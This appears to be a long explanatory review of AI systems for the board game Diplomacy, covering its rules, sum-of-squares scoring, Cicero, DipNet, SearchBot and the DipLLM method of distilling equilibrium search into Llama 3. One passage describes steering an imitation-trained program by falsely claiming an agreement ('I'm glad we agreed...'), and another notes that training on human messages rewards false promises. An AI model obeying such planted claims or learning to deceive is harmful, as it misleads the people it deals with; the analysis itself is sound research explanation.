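# Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning of General Language Models for the Game of Diplomacy

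## What is Diplomacy, and what are the ways to build an AI that plays it?

Diplomacy is a board game of negotiation and conquest for seven players. Allan B. Calhamer devised it in 1954 and published it in 1959. Each player controls one of the great powers of Europe in the years before the First World War. The powers are assigned at random, but nothing else in the game depends on chance. Before each turn, the players negotiate in private. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

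AI researchers have used Diplomacy for decades to test programs that have to cooperate and compete at the same time. In 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta, presented Cicero, a system built only for Diplomacy that negotiated with people in English and outscored most of them. General language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, can also play if someone describes the board to them in words. Several groups have since tried an approach between these two, training a general model further on Diplomacy.

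### How the game works

The powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 provinces of land and sea, and 34 of the land provinces are supply centres. A power may keep one unit on the board for each centre it controls. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), every power starts with three centres and three units, except Russia, which has four of each, and twelve centres start without an owner. A year consists of a spring turn and a fall turn. After the fall turn, each power takes control of the centres its units occupy, then builds or disbands units until it has as many units as centres. A power that controls 18 centres, a majority, wins. More often, no power reaches 18, and the survivors agree to a draw or stop at a set date.

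A unit is either an army or a fleet. All units are equally strong, and a province can hold only one. Each turn, a unit gets one order. It can hold its province or move to a neighbouring one. A fleet at sea can also convoy an army across the water, so an army can go from London to Norway in a single turn if there is a fleet in the North Sea. A unit can instead support another, giving up its own move to add its strength to the other unit's move or hold. If two units try to enter the same province with equal strength, neither moves. A lone attacker also cannot push out a lone defender, so players need support to take a defended province. They can support a rival's unit as readily as their own, and much of the talk between turns is about arranging this.

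An attack on a supporting unit usually cancels its support. A support order is also void if it does not match the move that the supported unit makes. The turn below combines two examples from the rulebook, with owners added for the armies in Munich and Bohemia.

| Player | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France | Army in Marseilles moves to Burgundy | Succeeds, with strength two |
| France | Army in Gascony supports Marseilles to Burgundy | Adds one to the attack |
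| Germany | Army in Burgundy holds | Has strength one and must retreat |
| Germany | Army in Munich moves to Tyrolia | Succeeds; nobody opposes it |
| Austria | Army in Bohemia supports Munich to Silesia | Void; the army stands still |

France attacks Burgundy with two against one, so the army from Marseilles goes in and the German army there has to leave, perhaps for Munich, which is now empty. Austria had expected the German army in Munich to move to Silesia and ordered support for that move, but the army went to Tyrolia instead. The support can't transfer to another move, so Austria has wasted one army for half a year. Germany would have kept France out of Burgundy if it had used the army in Munich to support the one there, because the attack would then have been two against two. The board doesn't show whether Germany lied about Silesia or meant it and changed its mind later, since the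 pieces end up in the same places either way.

Full-press Diplomacy allows free negotiation; "press" is the players' word for messages. In no-press Diplomacy, players can't send messages, but they can still signal to each other. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu, et al., 2019) mentions support orders as a way to propose an alliance and an offensive placement of units as a way to declare war. Most research on the game has used the no-press form because it lets a program learn to play the board without also learning to talk.

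### Keeping score

Since most games end without an outright winner, researchers need a way to grade a draw. The usual one is the sum-of-squares score. If player $i$ finishes with $C_i$ supply centres, the score is

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

where the sum runs over all seven players. Suppose a game stops with the centres divided as follows. The squares add up to 238.

| Supply centres | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
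|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 100 | 64 | 36 | 25 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Score | 42.0% | 26.9% | 15.1% | 10.5% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 0% |

The leader has 29% of the centres but gets 42% of the score, while the player with two centres gets less than 2%. The scoring therefore strongly rewards pulling ahead and gives almost nothing for survival alone. An outright winner gets 100%. Because the seven scores in a game always add up to 100%, equally good players average one seventh, or 14.3%, which is the baseline for nearly every result in this field.

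To compare two programs, researchers commonly run a 1v6 test. One program plays a single power, copies of the other play the remaining six, and the lone program's average score over many games is compared with the one-seventh share expected if the two were equally strong. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer et al., 2020) ran the test in both directions, with each program taking a turn as the lone player. Testing both ways matters because six copies of one program share habits, so the lone program can score badly either by playing poorly or by playing well in a style the six fail to predict.

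### Why the game is hard for a computer

Paquette and colleagues put the average number of possible orders at 26 per unit, with up to 34 units on the whole board. A single player in a standard game commands at most 17, because a player with 18 centres has already won. With 26 orders each, 17 units allow about $10^{24}$ combinations, and 34 units allow about $10^{48}$. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives $10^{64}$ as the upper end, which is more than an average of 26 produces. A program playing chess, Go or poker faces at most thousands of choices at a time. By either estimate, a Diplomacy program often cannot list its own options, let alone everyone else's, so it needs a way to come up with a few sensible ones.

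All the players also move at once. If a player always makes the best-looking move, rivals can predict it and prepare, so good play may need some randomness, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The number of players causes a deeper problem. Programs mastered chess and Go largely through self-play, learning from games against copies of themselves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play methods converge on a strategy that does not lose on average in a balanced game, whoever the opponent is. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why this guarantee disappears once players can help one another. There are arbitrarily many conventions for cooperating, people use only a few of them, and copies of a program that never encountered human play will probably settle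 on others. For example, programs that invented a language among themselves would almost certainly not invent English. The problem also arises without language. DORA, an earlier program that learned no-press Diplomacy from scratch, became superhuman at a two-player version of the game, but in the seven-player game it did very well among its own copies and badly among other players.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes Diplomacy as a game designed to make victory without help unlikely, but the rules don't enforce agreements to help. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* remind new players that lying is part of the game, but that someone who lies all the time will run out of allies. A program that plays Diplomacy therefore has to judge which promises to believe and be trustworthy enough for other players to believe its own.

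### Policies, training and search

In the technical literature, a policy is a player's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Building a Diplomacy program mostly means finding a good policy.

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating. Its weights, often billions of numbers, store what it has learned, and training adjusts them a little at a time. The weights of a general model come mostly from pretraining on enormous amounts of text. To use the model as a policy for Diplomacy, someone only has to give it a written description of the board and read its output as orders.

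Fine-tuning trains such a model further on data from one task. Adjusting all of the weights takes a lot of memory, so researchers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. LoRA can adjust it by adding the product of two smaller matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold only 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many.

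Fine-tuning and training from scratch can both use imitation learning, in which the model learns to predict what recorded players did. DipNet, built by Paquette and colleagues, was the first neural network to learn no-press Diplomacy from a large collection of human play, a dataset of more than 150,000 games. Given the orders that the human had already written for other units, it predicted the next order correctly 61.3% of the time. It predicted a power's complete set of orders correctly in 23.5% of cases. Imitation teaches a program human mistakes as well as human conventions, so Gray and colleagues trained their own version only on the moves of players with above-average ratings.

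In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high one. Nobody has to supply the right answer, so the model can in principle surpass its teachers. When Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet further by self-play, they rewarded it for each supply centre gained, penalised it for each one lost, and added up to 34 points for the final result. They included the rewards for centres because a game involves a great many orders, and the final result alone gives little information about which of them were good. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the further training made the program stronger among other self-play programs but weaker among programs that imitate people.

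Equilibrium search runs before each move during the game, adjusting all the players' policies against one another until no player could gain much by changing theirs alone. SearchBot, the program of Gray and colleagues, starts from an imitation policy trained on 46,148 human games. For each player, that policy proposes a shortlist of complete sets of orders, usually five times as many sets as the player has units. To judge a combination of everyone's orders, the program plays the game forward for two or three more movement phases, using the imitation policy for every player, and then estimates the final scores with a network trained for that purpose. The search runs for several hundred to several thousand rounds. In each round, it draws one set of orders per player, calculates how much better or worse each player's alternatives would have done against the other six players' draws, and shifts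 probability towards the alternatives with the best record so far. SearchBot then chooses its own orders using the policy the search produced for its player.

This procedure has a much weaker guarantee with seven players than with two, so the case for using it depends on how well it plays. SearchBot played 116 anonymous no-press games against people on a popular website. Its average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and it ranked 17th of 901 players. Later searches add a penalty for straying from human-like play, so that the program doesn't expect strange moves from people or make too many itself. Bakhtin and colleagues used reinforcement learning with this kind of search to train Diplodocus, which entered a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people. Its two versions had the best average scores among players with more than two games.

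### Three routes to a player

The easiest way to build an AI that plays Diplomacy is to prompt a general language model. The researcher gives the model instructions and a description of the position, and it answers with orders or with messages to the other powers. Its weights don't change, so researchers can try each new general model immediately, without a dataset or a training run. More elaborate versions have the model set itself subgoals, reason about the other players' motives, or review its earlier decisions before it answers. These methods can only draw on abilities the model already has, and Xu and colleagues argue that the underlying model's limits often lead to poor decisions in complicated situations.

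At the other end, some systems are built to play only Diplomacy, including DipNet, SearchBot, Diplodocus and Cicero. Their designers built the map into the networks and gathered huge numbers of games. DipNet chooses its moves directly from its network, while the other three add a search that uses the rules. These systems are strong but take a lot of computing power to build. According to Xu and colleagues, generating the games used to train Cicero's planning networks took up to 448 graphics processors.

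A middle approach is to train a general language model further on Diplomacy. The hope is that a model that can already read, write and reason will need far less Diplomacy data than a network trained from scratch, and that a single model can both negotiate and choose moves. The model can learn from records of human games, from the output of an equilibrium search, or by playing the game with reinforcement learning.

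These categories overlap. Cicero's language components also began as pretrained models, which Meta's team then fine-tuned on Diplomacy. Cicero is a special system because its language model writes the messages while a separate planner decides what to do.

### Cicero, the yardstick

The dialogue model was trained first on text from the internet and then on Diplomacy games. It has 2.7 billion parameters (weights), which is small compared with today's general models. The games came from webDiplomacy.net, which supplied 125,261, of which 40,408 contained messages, nearly 13 million in all. The model learned to predict each message from the conversation so far, the position, the recent orders, the sender's rating and other information. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) add in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that during play they always set the rating to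 the top bracket, so that the model would write like one of the better players.

That alone gives a model that sounds like a Diplomacy player, but it would agree to an attack that Cicero had no plan to make. To tie messages to moves, Bakhtin and colleagues gave the model an additional input called the intent, a set of planned orders for the sender and recipient. Records of human games contain no intents, and the orders people played are a poor substitute, because the sender may have lied or changed plans after writing. So the team trained a second model to infer, from a conversation up to a given message, which orders the two players seemed to be planning. They first removed the 5% of turns in which the messages looked most like lies, and they added made-up confirmations to the end of each conversation, as if both sides had agreed. On a small hand-labelled test, the inferred orders matched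 the message 97% of the time, against 77% for a simpler method. The team then trained the dialogue model on every message together with its inferred intent.

In a live game, the planner supplies the intent. If it plans to take Bulgaria with the other player's support, the dialogue model may write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Diplomacy experts on the team rated messages from 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had written them. They found 93% of the messages consistent with the plan when the model received both the position and an intent, 83% when it received the position but no intent, and 76% when it received only the conversation. They judged 37% of the full version's messages to be of notably high quality, up from 21% for the weakest version.

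Cicero's planner reruns whenever Cicero sends or receives a message. It starts with up to 35 plausible sets of orders per player, which come partly from a model that takes the conversation as input and partly from a policy trained by reinforcement learning without any conversation. Then, for each of the other six players in turn, it runs 256 rounds of search, assuming that the player wants a good result but also tends to act as people usually do after such a conversation. (The search is related to piKL-Hedge, whose formula matters most for DipLLM.) The resulting forecast of the player's orders depends on both what the player has promised and what they would gain by breaking the promise. If a rival has offered to withdraw a fleet but would gain a great deal by attacking, the planner still assigns some probability to the attack. Cicero combines the six forecasts and picks the orders with the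 highest expected score, with a slight preference for orders that fit what it has been saying.

The planner compares orders by estimating how good each resulting position is. These estimates come from self-play reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from human play. The players exchanged no messages during this training because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation, so Cicero never learned by reinforcement which messages win games. The team relied instead on the fact that human players' orders partly reflect their private agreements.

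When Cicero messages a player, the intent contains Cicero's own planned orders and the plausible orders for that player that would help Cicero most. This keeps its messages close to its current plan, though the planner may change the plan later.

The dialogue model made many mistakes, and a good part of the engineering went into filtering them out. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell real messages from corrupted ones, checked for nonsense such as a move that never happened or a reply that did not follow. They rejected 53% of the model's messages in the league games. Another check removed 19% because they made Cicero's own planned orders look less likely. A third check compared eight candidate messages by their probable effect on the recipient's moves and discarded the three worst if the differences were large enough, mainly to avoid telling an enemy about an attack. Simple rules handled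 insults, verbatim repetition and small talk about time zones.

Meta's team entered Cicero anonymously in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It played 40 games and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, which ranked it in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played five or more. Its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. The "more than double" in the paper's abstract compares these two averages. This comparison makes Cicero look slightly better than it was, because the scores in each game add up to 100%, so every point Cicero won also lowered its opponents' average. Cicero scored 1.8 times an even one-seventh share, which is still a very good result over 40 games.

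Negotiation in Cicero's games lasted five minutes a turn, so that a whole game fitted into two hours, and the other players did not know that one of them was a program. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped to hide Cicero's occasional blunders, and they expect longer negotiations to be harder for it. They also point out that Cicero chose its messages only for their effect on the current turn, without considering how they might affect its relationships with other players later in the game.

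A score like 25.8% reflects both how well a program chooses orders and how well it negotiates, and a program can be good at one without the other. SearchBot got a similar score against people without sending any messages, though it played a different form of the game against a different field, so the two scores don't show which program is stronger. The gap between a general model and Cicero therefore has two parts. A model might match Cicero's orders in no-press games but negotiate very badly, or it might persuade people to ally with it and then waste the alliance with void supports.

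## What does a language model learn from records of human games?

The record of an online Diplomacy game contains every position, each player's orders and, in full-press games, the messages players sent before giving those orders. To train a model by imitation, researchers split these records into pairs of inputs and targets. The input is what a player could see at some moment, and the target is what that player did next. For orders, the input describes the position, and the target might be "army in Paris moves to Burgundy". For messages, the input is the conversation so far, usually with some description of the position, and the target is the player's next message.

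The model gives the target a probability, and training adjusts the weights to raise it. More exactly, training reduces a quantity called the loss:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the input and $y_t$ is the next piece of the target, such as one unit's order or one word of a message. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the move to Burgundy a probability of 50%, and 3.0 if it gave the move 5%.

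This formula doesn't include the game's result, so a blunder counts as much as a brilliant order. If 60% of players in a certain position moved to Burgundy and 40% held, the loss is lowest when the model assigns those same probabilities to the two orders, even if moving to Burgundy is a mistake.

### Copying orders

DipNet, the 2019 program of Paquette and colleagues, learned to predict orders in this way. Its input listed each province's terrain, any unit there and the owner of any supply centre. It also included the orders from the last movement phase, which offer clues about who is friendly with whom. Sixteen layers of the network combined each province's information with that of its neighbours. A second part then wrote the orders one unit at a time, roughly from the top left of the map to the bottom right, so that each order could depend on the earlier ones. A filter removed illegal orders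 before every choice.

DipNet predicted 61.3% of single orders correctly when it built on the human's earlier orders, and 47.5% when it had to build on its own earlier predictions. An untrained network with the same filter got about 6.5% right. Support orders were harder to predict because they have to fit another unit's move. DipNet got 40.3% of them right for the first unit in its sequence and 32.2% for the sixteenth.

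This was enough to beat the hand-written programs of the time, the best of which was Albert. One copy of DipNet playing against six copies of Albert won 28.9% of 208 games outright, while one copy of Albert playing against six copies of DipNet won 5.8% of 278.

DipNet cooperated less than people did in no-press games, with 7.4% of its support orders helping another player's unit, compared with 14.7% of theirs. The training data may be part of the reason. About two thirds of the games were full-press games with the messages removed, a mismatch that a reviewer of the paper by Paquette and colleagues pointed out. When two people had arranged a support in conversation, DipNet saw the order but not the messages behind it. Gray and colleagues later added the form of the game each record came from to their network's input. With this and other changes, their imitation policy scored 20.2% against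 six DipNets.

### Copying messages

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned general language models on human messages to see whether the models would then negotiate more like people. To describe how people negotiate, they first adapted a list of eight tactics from earlier research on the game and grouped them under Aristotle's three modes of persuasion.

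| Mode | Tactic | Content of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility (ethos) | Game move | Plans or goals for a move |
| Credibility (ethos) | Share information | News about a third player's moves |
| Logic (logos) | Reasoning | Justification of a move, or speculation about one |
| Emotion (pathos) | Rapport | Building trust and mutual understanding |
| Emotion (pathos) | Apology | Regret about a past move |
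| Emotion (pathos) | Personal thoughts | The sender's opinions or feelings |
| Emotion (pathos) | Compliment | Praise for the recipient or their moves |
| Emotion (pathos) | Reassurance | Encouragement about the recipient's position |

One message can use several tactics. To label messages in bulk, the team used a language model as a judge, which answered eight yes-or-no questions about each message. They checked its labels against those of three experts, all co-authors, who annotated 128 messages. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It suits labels that are rarely "yes", as most of these were. The experts' average agreement with one another was 0.678.

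The team tried three small models as judges, with and without written instructions and examples. Qwen3-8B, given both, agreed most closely with the experts. On average, the models agreed moderately with the experts, and more than the crowd workers who had labelled the messages for an earlier study did. Apologies and compliments were easy to recognise, but personal thoughts were hard. A judge of this quality can reveal large differences between two sets of messages, but small differences need more caution.

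Qwen3-8B then labelled the messages in 4,000 games from webDiplomacy. Players who used any of the eight tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlations ranged from 0.13 for personal thoughts to 0.24 for game moves, and even the strongest accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains. Statistical models that used all the tactics correctly predicted whether a player would gain centres about 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Eventual winners also used more tactics than losers with the same number of centres, at least when they held four to eight.

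Much of this comes from how much people wrote. When Li and colleagues controlled for message length, discussing game moves and building rapport were still associated with gains. Apologies and compliments had almost no association with results, and the other four tactics, including reasoning, were associated with slightly worse results. It's also unclear what causes what. A player with a promising attack has more moves to discuss, so talk about moves may be more a result of a good position than a cause of it.

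To compare models with people, the team took 1,000 negotiations from the human games and had each model write a reply in place of one player. The prompt included the position, the recent orders and the conversation. The judge labelled the replies, and the team divided each label by the number of sentences and averaged over all the negotiations. This gives a profile of eight numbers for the model, $\mathbf{m}$, and another for the humans, $\mathbf{h}$. One of their measures of the difference was the cosine distance,

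$$1 - \frac{\mathbf{m} \cdot \mathbf{h}}{\lVert \mathbf{m} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert}$$

which is zero when the two profiles have the same proportions, whatever their overall size.

The three models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct; a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1; and Magistral, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, Magistral was closest to the humans and the R1-trained Llama was furthest from them, with the largest differences in how it discussed moves and shared information.

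The team selected 18,420 human messages from phases in which supply-centre counts rose, and fine-tuned each model on them with LoRA for about a day on four GPUs. In their sample training pair, the input message proposes an alliance against England and asks for Sweden, and the target is the human's reply, which welcomes a demilitarised zone but doesn't commit on Sweden. The training template includes an instruction, the message received and the reply, but not the board position, so a model can learn from these pairs how people put off a request, but not when the position gives them a reason to.

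The gains were small. Li and colleagues report that cosine distance improved by 2.2% for the R1-trained Llama and 0.7% for Magistral. All three models moved closer to people on most of the social tactics, especially rapport, compliments and apologies, but still had difficulty with personal thoughts and reassurance. The team also counted words associated with each mode of persuasion. The tuned model was closer to human usage than the base model in six of nine comparisons and further away in three. However, the team writes in the caption that the values were "swapped between Base and LoRA" and doesn't explain why, so the direction of these changes is in some doubt.

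One sample message from the tuned R1-trained Llama offers to move an army from Belgium to Moscow and a fleet from Kiel to St Petersburg. The message is friendly and specific, but neither unit could reach its destination in one turn. The judge checks whether a message proposes a move but not whether the move is possible, so an offer like this still counts as a tactic that people use.

### Sounding human, predicting humans and winning

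Training on human records could make a model write more like a person, predict people better, or win more often. Li and colleagues measured only the first. They did not ask the tuned models to predict anyone's orders, and they acknowledge that they did not test them in games. Their result therefore does not yet show whether the training improves play, and the weak link between tactics and gains in the human games is a poor substitute for testing the models in games.

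DipNet's accuracy figures measure how well it predicts human orders, and later no-press research shows that a network can predict well and still play poorly. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* trains an improved imitation network and tests it in games with seven other programs, drawing the players for each game at random. The network's average score was 7.9%, about half an even share. A program that used the same kind of network to suggest orders, but chose among them by search, averaged 31.3%. A program can also play well but predict poorly, as with DORA, which learned without human games and predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

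A program can predict people accurately and also play well. Researchers added a penalty to the search for departing from human-like play. At one setting of the penalty, the program predicted people as accurately as the imitation network did and still scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of that network. A Diplomacy player can use a good model of people to forecast what the others will do, but it is a much less reliable guide to the player's own orders.

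A program trained only to imitate human players can also be manipulated through messages. Meta AI's announcement of its system, *CICERO* (2022), describes a player who tells the program, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In the human records, people write this after reaching an agreement, and the unit then usually leaves. A program that has learned this pattern may move out of Paris even if it agreed to nothing and the move is disastrous. Anyone who discovers this can use such messages to direct its moves. Meta AI gave Cicero a separate planner to choose its moves, partly to avoid this problem.

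### Is a copy of average players an average player?

The model is trained to reproduce its data, so it can be expected to play about as well as the people whose games it learned from. In a partial exception from chess, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a language-model-style network on game records and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data.

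The explanation depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable choices. At temperature $T$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose that players find the right move 60% of the time and otherwise make one of four different mistakes, 10% each. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each move as often as the players did. At 0.5, the probabilities are squared before rescaling, and the right move rises to 90%. At still lower temperatures the model almost never errs, because the players' mistakes were spread over several moves and the right move was more common than any one of them.

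Lowering the sampling temperature does not correct mistakes that most players make. If 60% of players choose a bad move and 40% the good one, a model that imitates them will choose the bad move 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. Shared mistakes are likely where good play requires looking several turns ahead. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* describes this pattern in Maia, a family of chess programs that imitate players of different strengths. The weakest Maia appears to beat the players it copies, but the strongest, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, seems to play worse than they do except in very fast games.

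Diplomacy probably resembles the harder case, since the benefit of an order often appears only turns later and depends on six other people. The imitation network that averaged 7.9% already used a temperature of 0.5, and DipNet, at 0.1, averaged 3.7% in the same pool. But half the programs in that pool used search, so these scores don't show whether the networks were weaker than the people they had copied. A low temperature also makes a player more predictable, which matters little in chess but can be a serious disadvantage when everyone moves at once.

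Researchers can instead train a model to copy only the better players, as Gray and colleagues did with orders. The games that Li and colleagues used were also filtered. The website's administrator picked out players with good ratings who had won more than one game, and included only games with more than three such players. Filtering improves the examples, but the training still gives the model no way to find a move or an argument that the better players missed.

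### Lies and access

Human records also contain lies. The dataset *Diplomacy* has 17,289 messages labelled for deception by their senders and receivers, but ordinary game records have no such labels. A false promise and a sincere one can have the same wording, and training rewards the model equally for reproducing either. Selecting messages by success doesn't reliably remove the lies. Li and colleagues kept messages from phases with a gain in centres, and this filter would keep a message that won a centre by deceiving the centre's owner.

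Large collections of messages are also hard to get. Paquette and colleagues left the messages out of their dataset, but still asked researchers who wanted it for a project summary and a signed confidentiality agreement. Meta AI's *Request for proposals* (2022) limited access to the human games and messages used to train Cicero to accredited academic institutions and recognised non-governmental organisations whose research proposals Meta accepted, and applications closed on 24 February 2023. Li and colleagues licensed their 4,000 games from webDiplomacy's administrator.

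## How does DipLLM learn from equilibrium search?

Equilibrium search compares options by their estimated results, so it can find orders that human players missed, but it has to run again before every move. DipLLM, which Xu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, does not need to search during play. A search program first works through many no-press positions, and a general language model then learns to give the orders that the search favoured.

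The method has four steps:

1. DipNet, the imitation network, plays no-press games, which supply the positions.
2. In each position, piKL-Hedge looks for an equilibrium and estimates how good each player's options are.
3. A program converts the position and the orders into English, with one training example for each unit.
4. Llama 3 8B, a general model from Meta with 8 billion weights, learns from these examples through LoRA.

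The largest training set that Xu and colleagues compared came from 500 games. That is few by the standards of the field, but each game yields many examples, since 22 units are on the board on the first turn alone. Training went through the data five times.

The positions come from DipNet's games, so the model learns about the situations that DipNet gets into. Stronger opponents may lead the model into different ones. Xu and colleagues consider this dependence on other programs' data a limitation and suggest that a model could instead generate its own games by self-play.

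### What the search computes

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* introduced piKL-Hedge, which treats each turn as a separate small game. Each player has a shortlist of joint orders, which each combine one order for every unit the player has. The original version took up to 30 joint orders per player from an imitation policy. Xu and colleagues allowed up to 50, with at most six candidate orders per unit. A value network, trained beforehand, estimates each player's reward from the position that would result.

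The search then runs for 256 SearchBot-style rounds. In each round, it tests every joint order on a player's shortlist against the orders drawn for the other six players. The average result so far for a joint order $a$ is its Q-value, $Q_i(s,a)$, the reward that player $i$ can expect from it in position $s$. After each round, the program recalculates the policies from the new averages.

To keep the policies human-like, piKL-Hedge makes each player maximise

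$$\text{expected reward} - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

where $\pi$ is the player's policy and $\tau$ is the anchor policy, which imitates people. Xu and colleagues used DipNet as the anchor. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in the name. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. For example, if the anchor splits its probability evenly between two joint orders and the player's policy splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that costs 0.037, so the change is worth making only if it raises the expected score by more than 3.7 percentage points.

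Xu and colleagues write $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty and give the resulting policy as

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\{Q_i(s,a) + \beta \log \tau_i(a \mid s)\}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the program calculates the right-hand side for every candidate and then divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter $\beta$ sets how much extra expected reward makes up for an order being less common in human play. If people choose one joint order 100 times as often as another, the two orders' values of $\log \tau$ differ by 4.6. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Xu and colleagues used, the rarer order becomes equally probable if its expected reward is 0.46 higher. At $\beta = 0.001$, its expected reward has to be only 0.0046 higher.

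The Meta team had tried both values in its own program. At 0.1, the search predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did. At 0.001, it was less human-like but stronger, and it beat a search with no penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in predicting human orders. Xu and colleagues chose a much heavier pull towards human play than the slight one that strengthened Meta's program.

Their formula also leaves something out. Bakhtin and colleagues write the original rule as

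$$\pi_i(a) \propto \exp\left\{\frac{Q_i(a) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a)}{\kappa + \lambda}\right\}$$

where $\kappa$ shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Dividing by a small number magnifies every difference between the candidates. Consider two joint orders, one that people choose 80% of the time, with an expected score of 15%, and one that they choose 20% of the time, with an expected score of 25%. The table gives the probability of the rarer but better order under each formula, once $\kappa$ is negligible.

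| Weight of the penalty ($\lambda$ or $\beta$) | Original formula | Formula of Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | Almost 0% |
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 49% |
| 0.01 | Over 99% | 52% |

In the original formula, a heavy penalty reproduces the human policy and a light one lets the program pursue the best score. Without the denominator, a heavy penalty exaggerates people's preference for their favourite choice, and a light one leaves the policy nearly random, at least if rewards are shares of the final score. The two formulas always rank the candidates in the same order and differ only in how strongly they favour the top ones. Xu and colleagues took most of their search settings from the original implementation, so their search probably included the denominator, and their formula may be a shorthand. The difference still matters for training because they also use the undivided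 expression to weight the examples.

### One unit at a time

A player with ten units and six options for each has about 60 million possible joint orders. DipLLM doesn't choose among them directly. The model picks an order for one unit, the program adds it to the prompt, and the model then picks an order for the next unit with the earlier ones in view. Ten questions with six options each replace one question with 60 million. In symbols, for a player with $D$ units,

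$$\pi(a^1, \dots, a^D \mid s) = \prod_{d=1}^{D} \pi^d(a^d \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^{d-1})$$

where $a^d$ is the order for unit number $d$. Xu and colleagues call this autoregressive factorization. DipNet writes its orders in the same way.

The search, however, rates only joint orders, while the model needs a target for each unit. How good a move by the army in Paris is may depend on what the army in Marseilles does, and the model has not chosen that yet. To deal with this, Xu and colleagues give each order a value that takes in everything the remaining units could still do. Write $J(a) = Q_i(s,a) + \beta \log \tau_i(a \mid s)$ for the joint score, the expression inside the exponential above. The unit-level Q-value is then

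$$Q^d(s, a^1, \dots, a^d) = \log \sum_{a^{d+1}, \dots, a^D} \exp\{J(a^1, \dots, a^D)\}$$

where the sum runs over all possible orders for the units that come later. For the last unit there is nothing left to sum over, and the value is simply the joint score. Although it is called a Q-value, it includes the pull of the anchor policy as well as the expected reward. The target for each unit gives every option a probability proportional to $\exp\{Q^d\}$.

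A small example with two French armies shows how this works. The army in Paris can move to Burgundy or hold, and the army in Marseilles can support that move or go to Spain. The joint scores below are invented.

| Paris | Marseilles | Joint score $J$ | $\exp(J)$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to Burgundy | Supports that move | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.44 |
| Moves to Burgundy | Moves to Spain | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.26 |
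| Holds | Supports a move to Burgundy | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Holds | Moves to Spain | 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.24 |

The exponentials add up to 6.23, and dividing each by this total gives the probabilities in the last column. The third option scores badly because the support is void if the unit in Paris doesn't move.

We can also calculate the probabilities one army at a time. Moving Paris leads to the first two rows, whose exponentials add up to 4.37, so its unit-level Q-value is $\log 4.37 = 1.47$. Holding leads to the other two, which add up to 1.86, for a Q-value of 0.62. Paris therefore moves with probability $4.37 / 6.23 = 0.70$. Given that it moves, Marseilles supports it with probability $2.72 / 4.37 = 0.62$. Multiplying the unrounded probabilities gives a 0.44 chance of both, the same as in the table.

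The 4.37 cancels because it is the numerator for Paris and the denominator for Marseilles. With more units, every intermediate total cancels in the same way, which leaves

$$\prod_{d=1}^{D} \pi^d(a^d \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^{d-1}) = \frac{\exp\{J(a^1, \dots, a^D)\}}{\sum_{b} \exp\{J(b)\}}$$

where $b$ runs over all the joint orders. The right-hand side is the joint policy that the search was aiming for. This is Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues, and it amounts to the chain rule of probability, which holds for any joint distribution and any order of the units. It guarantees that splitting the decision loses nothing if every unit follows its target exactly.

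It requires each unit's order to depend on the earlier choices. If Marseilles's order were chosen independently of Paris's, it would be the support about half the time, and the void combination would occur in 15% of cases instead of 6%.

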